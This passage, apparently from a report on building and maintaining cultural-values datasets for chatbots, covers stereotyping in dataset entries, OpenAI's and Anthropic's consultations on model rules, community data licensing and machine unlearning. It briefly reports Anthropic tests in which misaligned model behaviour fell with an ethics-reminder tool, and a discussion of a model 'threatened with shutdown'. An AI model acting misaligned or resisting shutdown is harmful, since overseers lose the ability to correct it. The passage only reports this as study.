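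Her other example is the anthropologist Gerd Baumann's study of Southall, in London, where officials divided residents into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. Many older people identified more with a region such as the Punjab or with a particular Caribbean island, and some younger people were developing an "Asian" identity that crossed religious lines. The five labels described them badly, but the communities used the labels too, so the labels became part of how people saw themselves. A widely used chatbot could make a dataset's categories part of how people see themselves in the same way.

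### Replies to the case against essentialism

Dataset entries have to simplify, because one that listed every Singaporean's view of every parent would be useless. Phillips, too, regards generalisation as unavoidable. That justifies leaving out detail, but "have always" and "unlike Westerners" add claims that the informants' answers don't support. The sensible standard is whether an entry goes beyond its evidence in a way that could change the advice a user gets.

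Another reply is that some norms are widely shared. Fischer and Schwartz found broad agreement across countries about which values matter most, and all 24 of Susan Weller's informants in Guatemala classified nine diseases the same way. Inventing a dispute where a developer looked for one and found none would be just as misleading. But Phillips points out that treating all people as basically alike can make it seem harmless to expect a minority to adopt the majority's practices. So an entry may report that 97 of 100 informants agreed, but it shouldn't treat the other three as outsiders or assume that the 97 will think the same in ten years.

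The most difficult reply is that groups sometimes present themselves as united on purpose. Gayatri Spivak used the term "strategic essentialism" for invoking a category such as "women" for political ends while recognising that it doesn't hold up in theory. She was discussing historians trying to recover the outlook of rebels from documents written by the people suppressing them. She later distanced herself from what she saw as misuses of the idea. Abu-Lughod grants that a shared identity can help people organise, but warns that it hides differences of class, age and experience among them.

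A community organisation may have good reasons to tell a developer that its members all look after their own parents, especially if hostile politicians claim the opposite. A reviewer who qualifies that statement for accuracy could weaken the group. But the statement is a political slogan with a particular audience and purpose, and the people who use it can stop. If a chatbot repeats it privately to a young woman in the community, a message meant for outsiders puts pressure on her. The best solution is to record the statement as the organisation's public position, with its date and audience, and to ask members separately about their own views.

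### Whether experts are more prone to these faults

Abu-Lughod gives a reason to suspect experts in particular. She argues that generalising is the language of professionals who appear to stand outside what they describe, and that it gives them authority over the people described. The American Anthropological Association conceded part of this in 2021, when it apologised for the discipline's research on Indigenous communities. It acknowledged that anthropologists had often "assigned themselves the status of 'expert'" on those communities' histories, and that many had not respected the communities' own knowledge (Abu-Lughod 2025, *From the Politics of Representation to the Ethics of Decolonization*).

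But other ways of collecting values produce the same faults. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday norms based on Reddit posts, includes explanations that show different ways of reasoning, yet its builders used the most common answers for training. AlKhamissi and colleagues mark this dataset and CIVICS, which five researchers labelled, as each having four of the six faults they list. Two datasets are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that avoiding experts solves the problem.

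Each way of collecting values seems prone to a different fault. Experts who share the same training can make a community look more coherent than it is, and an expert's fieldwork may be 20 years old. Surveys give better evidence of disagreement, but their results can still be reduced to a single average. Community organisations are the most likely to present the community as united. Asking "the community" also leaves open who belongs to it, which Abu-Lughod considers no easier to determine than who counts as "local".

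Experts also have some advantages. Anthropologists have spent decades criticising these faults, and scholars built the Database of Religious History to keep conflicting answers. Experts probably don't make these faults more often than others, but readers are less likely to challenge the ones they make. A study could test this by having experts, community members and crowdworkers each write 100 entries from the same interviews, then having reviewers count the faults without knowing who wrote each entry.

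### What the 2026 guidelines cover

Branco and colleagues wrote 15 rules for people who create questions about a culture, and tested them on Portugal. Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions, and a separate team checked them. The rules fall into three groups, which cover wording, keeping an insider's point of view, and separating models that know the culture from those that don't. Each rule below comes with one of their rejected examples and one of their accepted ones.

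| Rule | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The question is factual | Who is right in the debate over legalising abortion? | In what year did the newest bridge over the capital's river open? |
| It has only one possible answer | What is the main form of public transport in large cities? | In what year did the republican revolution take place? |
| Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal knows the answer | Who founded the newspaper *Diário de Notícias*? | Who was the first king? |
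| The answer relies on information at least three years old | Who is the current prime minister? | Who was prime minister during the COVID-19 pandemic? |
| The answer differs from that of other Portuguese-speaking countries | What was the dictatorship that ruled for most of the 20th century called? | When did the most recent democratic regime begin? |

These rules keep out many stereotypes, but largely by excluding anything people dispute. That works for testing facts, but a values dataset should include questions like the rejected one about abortion, and the developer has to record who gives which answer.

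Some of the rules would introduce the faults a values reviewer looks for. Requiring an answer that everyone knows assumes agreement from the start, and nine students had to judge what everyone knows. Requiring answers that differ from those of other countries makes Portugal look more distinctive than it is. Under another rule, the team preferred questions that ChatGPT gets wrong, so the low scores on the finished test partly reflect this selection.

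The warning about generic sentences also applies well to values. So does the rule that a question should sound like ordinary conversation and leave out the country's name, because that is how the daughter would ask it.

### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can begin by checking 100 randomly chosen entries. If none has a particular fault, that fault probably affects fewer than 3% of entries in the whole dataset.

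1. **Look for generic sentences.** Mark every entry that describes "Singaporeans" or "people in Japan" without saying how many people the team asked. Return to the original answers and add the numbers.
2. **Look for words that make a value permanent.** "Traditional", "always" and "deeply rooted" need historical evidence. Every entry needs the year in which informants answered.
3. **Imagine a member who disagrees.** If the wording implies that she isn't a real member of the community, rewrite it. Then check whether the team's recruitment rules excluded people like her.
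4. **Change the name of the group.** Ask people from another country whether the entry would also be true of them. If they say yes, keep the entry but remove any suggestion that the value is unique.
5. **Compare coverage across groups.** If a dataset mentions pressure on daughters in 30% of its Singaporean entries and 2% of its American ones, find out whether the team asked both groups about it.
6. **Trace ten entries back to the interviews.** List what disappeared on the way, such as the remark about the brother. If the same kind of remark keeps disappearing, the categories need changing.
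7. **Show entries to people who didn't contribute.** Ask whether they recognise their community and what they would correct. Ty P. Kāwika Tengan, an anthropologist who studied a Hawaiian men's group he belonged to, shared his dissertation with the group, and one member took offence. According to Abu-Lughod, this led to a series of conversations about his work and his responsibilities.
8. **Ask an old question again.** A new sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is enough to detect a change as large as the one on same-sex marriage between 2009 and 2019, but not the smaller one since 2015.
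9. **Test the trained model.** Ask the daughter's question 100 times in different words, and compare the spread of advice with the spread of answers in the dataset. If 40% of informants would accept her leaving and the chatbot never suggests it, rewording the entries won't be enough.

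## Deciding who uses, owns and revises the result

A reviewer who finds a misleading entry can recommend a change, but usually only the developer can make it. AI companies have similar control over the rules they write for their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked outsiders what those rules should contain, but both kept the final decision.

### What OpenAI asked the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their views with the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. About a third lived in the United States, so the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each.

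OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of them. Participants, who didn't read the Spec, ranked four replies to each prompt, explained the ranking, scored a ready-made list of criteria and added their own.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of replies, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. OpenAI warns that some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the text of the Spec. People and the model disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

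OpenAI tried two methods for turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a model looked for disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted the changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant.

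### Which proposals OpenAI adopted

Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey couldn't reveal, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new wording clarifies that this means content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI already intended to allow but deferred, saying that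 safeguards needed more work. Seven weeks later, the company had announced that it would allow erotica for adults, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025).

In these examples, OpenAI clarified its existing rules but refused to adopt the different rules some participants wanted. The refusal may have been right, since someone ranking four replies can't see what millions of targeted messages would do. But participants couldn't respond to OpenAI's reasons or appeal its decision.

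OpenAI published its reasons along with the survey data. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which anyone at the company can propose a change and a group of staff from many departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, alongside problems found in testing, new policies and new products. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI put the Spec under CC0, which lets anyone copy and adapt it. A community could therefore write its own version, but it couldn't make OpenAI's models follow it.

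### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

Anthropic's equivalent document for its model Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers.

Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a meeting with about 15 religious thinkers in late March 2026. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a religious body authorised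 anyone to speak for its members.

People who attended the March meeting understood its purpose was to help refine the constitution. Anthropic describes the aim more cautiously, saying it hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviour it tests. The announcement doesn't list any proposals for the constitution that Anthropic adopted or refused. Green recalled that participants weren't always clear about what would happen next.

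In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The company hasn't yet established how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

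That experiment was about how to make Claude keep to its existing values. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* describes Christian leaders discussing whether a model threatened with shutdown resembles a creature facing death. Both differ from asking a Sikh or Catholic authority what a chatbot should tell members of their faith about caring for a parent. None of these accounts describes Anthropic asking that.

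Green believes Anthropic is sincere. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that sincerity is the right thing to assess and would look at companies' actions and business incentives. A list of proposals, with Anthropic's decision and reason for each, would give outsiders something to assess.

Others have sent criticism without a meeting. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues ask Anthropic to use human rights law to define the ethical terms it leaves undefined. This would let outsiders check the company against a standard it didn't write. But that standard, like the positions in PALMS, would favour some views of family duty over others.

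### Why a public vote is not enough

An earlier Anthropic experiment came closer to letting the public decide, because members of the public proposed and voted on the principles used to train a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles, but concludes that companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them.

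If the vote were binding, the majority's principles would also govern the model for users who rejected them, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out. A national vote on the daughter's duty to her father would determine what the chatbot tells her, whether or not her family agrees with the result.

Consultation can also benefit companies more than the people they consult. Peter and Devlin cite the argument that it gives companies "a degree of political legitimacy" while they keep control of the model.

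### Data that the community keeps

In all these consultations, people commented on a model that the company owned. A community can gain more control by holding the data and setting conditions for its use.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out what this should involve for Indigenous peoples:

- **Collective benefit:** the data should benefit the people they come from.
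- **Authority to control:** those people should be able to govern how others collect and use the data.
- **Responsibility:** whoever works with the data should show how this supports the people's self-determination.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

The alliance wrote CARE to complement the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all the FAIR principles and still be available to a company that the community would have refused.

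Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can keep control of its data. In 2018, it asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases, and about 2,500 supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build Māori speech recognition. It turned down a company that wanted to buy language data, and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under this licence, Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own them, decides who may use them and expects the people who supplied them to benefit.

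The licence controls only Te Hiku's recordings, so developers can still find similar material elsewhere. OpenAI used audio from the web to train Whisper, a speech recognition system released in 2022 that handles Māori. A licence can still deny developers the best collection and the community's endorsement.

Te Hiku's recordings are also of speech, which raises fewer disputes than values do. Listeners who agree on how to pronounce a word may still disagree about what a daughter owes her father. Te Hiku's approach to licensing requires an organisation that people already trust. Māori tribes own Te Hiku, but no comparable body can license data for all adult children in Singapore.

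### The proposal to decentralise alignment

Peter and Devlin would extend community control from the data to part of the model. They build on a proposal by Kush Varshney that uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A community could train its own set, keep its raw data private and license only the trained parameters.

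The main example is a video game whose characters talk through a language model. A community would train the portrayal of its own members and license it to the studio. If the studio wrote a storyline that the community found disrespectful, the community could revoke the licence.

They don't recommend this for every use. For a chatbot that informs voters, they want central oversight by democratic institutions or a trusted third party, because separate chatbots for each political party could create echo chambers. Political parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design the chatbot, which would present a range of reasonable views.

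Peter and Devlin suggest that public agencies, media companies or nonprofits could pay for the voting chatbot, and that universities or public funds could provide tools for communities. They acknowledge that many communities lack the time, money or expertise to train anything, and that funding will probably limit the whole approach. Licence fees might help a community that a studio wants to portray, but poor communities that no company wants to portray would earn nothing. If the studio paid for the training as well, it could choose which communities took part.

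**Who settles conflicts?** In a game, communities don't have to agree, and a faction that dislikes its community's version can make its own. Peter and Devlin give the example of bankers who split off to form "bankers for Bitcoin". This works because a game can have many bankers, but it works less well for advice. If the father belongs to a traditional group and the daughter to a reforming one, each could receive a version of the chatbot that supports their side, which wouldn't resolve their disagreement. For the voting chatbot, Peter and Devlin accept that a central authority may have to decide when people can't reach consensus.

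Peter and Devlin warn that people could use respect for local values to justify oppressing members of a community, and suggest that studios may need to moderate what the models produce. Such moderation gives the company a veto again. Splitting off is also little help to a young woman who depends on her family for money and housing, because she can't easily organise a rival group and train a model.

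The company and the community could limit the veto without abolishing it by agreeing in advance on a short list of harms that override local norms, such as advice to coerce a family member, and letting an outside panel hear disputes. The dataset could still record that some people hold an overridden norm. It's useful for a daughter to know that her relatives would pressure her to stay, but it wouldn't help her if the chatbot pressured her too.

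The proposal has not yet been tested. Peter and Devlin call for trials to find out how far communities can control what a model produces and how much power the original developer keeps.

### A record for one entry

To correct an entry, whoever holds the dataset needs to know where it came from. The record below is for the fictional question about the ageing father, and any details not in the story are invented.

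| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | What do people in Singapore expect of an adult child whose father can't live alone and who has a job offer abroad? |
| Answers | "Strong duty": three informants. "Some duty": two |
| Kind of value | Perceived community value; personal views stored separately |
| Date and method | March 2026; individual interviews in English |
| Informants | Five residents aged 29 to 61, four of them graduates; recruited through an elder-care charity |
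| Perspective | All five are adult children; no parent needing care and no paid carer took part |
| Dissent and conditions | One informant said nobody would ask her brother the same question. She personally thought paid care and a nightly call would be enough |
| Permitted uses | Testing and training chatbots that give family advice; any other use needs the charity's agreement |
| Who holds the names | The charity; the developer has only a code for each informant |
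| Corrections | June 2026: a reader objected that the labels can't record a duty that depends on how the parent behaved. Objection attached; answers unchanged |
| Withdrawal | Informants contact the charity; the developer removes the answer within 30 days |
| Where it has gone | Dataset version 1.2; chatbot released in May 2026 |
| Ask again | March 2029, or earlier if the Maintenance of Parents Act changes or five members challenge the entry |

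The line on perspective shows that nobody asked a father, a gap readers could not have seen from the answers alone. The record also includes the remark about the brother, which the original labelling left out.

A record that gave the woman's age, religion, street and family circumstances might identify her to a neighbour, so the developer should publish broad categories and keep the full record private, especially for small communities.

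### Corrections and withdrawals

Developers should handle corrections, disagreements and withdrawals of consent differently. If an informant says the team misquoted her, the developer should correct the entry and log the change. If another member of the community disagrees with it, the developer should add the objection and keep the original answers, because replacing them would treat the latest critic's view as the whole community's. If an informant withdraws consent, the developer should delete her answer.

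Deleting one answer can change the result. If one of the three people who chose "strong duty" withdraws, the remaining answers are tied two to two. A developer who kept only the majority label couldn't detect the tie.

Someone outside the development team should be able to hear complaints about a refusal. Otherwise the developer judges objections to its own work, as OpenAI did with its survey. The charity in the example could hear these complaints, except those about how the charity recruited the informants. The developer should also set a deadline and publish every decision, including refusals, with a reason.

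### Why a withdrawn entry can persist

Deleting an entry from a dataset doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it. During training, each example slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and later examples change the same parameters again, so nobody can pick out the ones that hold one contributor's answer and erase them.

The reliable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the training and repeat the training without the entry. This can be quick for a small cultural dataset. Czolgowski and Iyasele's training run, for example, took 15 minutes. It takes much longer if the company has since added other stages of training, because it must repeat those too.

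In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed when data is withdrawn. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. A withdrawal then requires retraining only the model that used the withdrawn data. However, running many large language models side by side would cost far more than running one. Peter and Devlin's proposal offers a similar advantage at lower cost because it keeps a separate set of numbers for each community, so a developer could retrain one set and leave the base model alone.

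Other methods adjust the finished model so it behaves as if it had never seen the entry, or block certain replies. These are quicker, but it is hard to prove that they removed the entry's influence, and later training can sometimes restore it.

Deleting a written value from a public dataset doesn't remove the copies people may have already downloaded or translated, or the examples they may have generated from it, which can number in the thousands. A developer can require deletion in the licence and tell known users about a withdrawal, but it can't reach users it doesn't know about.

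Even a perfect removal might not change the chatbot's reply, because the model's pretraining data probably includes many other statements about filial duty in Singapore. Withdrawal gives the informant control over her own contribution, but not over how the model represents her community. Developers should explain both limits before asking for consent.

### When to collect again and what upkeep costs

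Because values change at different speeds, a single review date will be too early for some entries and too late for others. A reasonable plan sets a date and lists events that would bring it forward, such as a new law, a public controversy or a cluster of objections. The developer can then ask a small new sample of people the original question before deciding whether to repeat the whole collection.

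With 100 people in each round, this check can't reliably distinguish a difference of less than about 14 percentage points from chance. Lowering that threshold to 5 points would take about 770 people in each round. The five informants in the example are too few for any such comparison, so the next round should start with a larger group.

The World Wide Dishes team already did a lot of unseen work, such as answering messages and checking picture licences, and upkeep would add to it. Checking each of the project's 765 dishes for ten minutes a year would take about 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. The same check on Re3Culture's 6,402 answers would take about 1,070 hours, or over half a year of full-time work, not counting the time needed to recruit new informants.

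Research grants usually end soon after a dataset appears, but people may train models on it for years. A developer should therefore set aside money for upkeep before collecting anything, and name an organisation to take over the records if the team disbands. If nobody can afford to maintain the dataset, it is better to publish it with an expiry date, after which the team advises against using it to describe the community as it is now.
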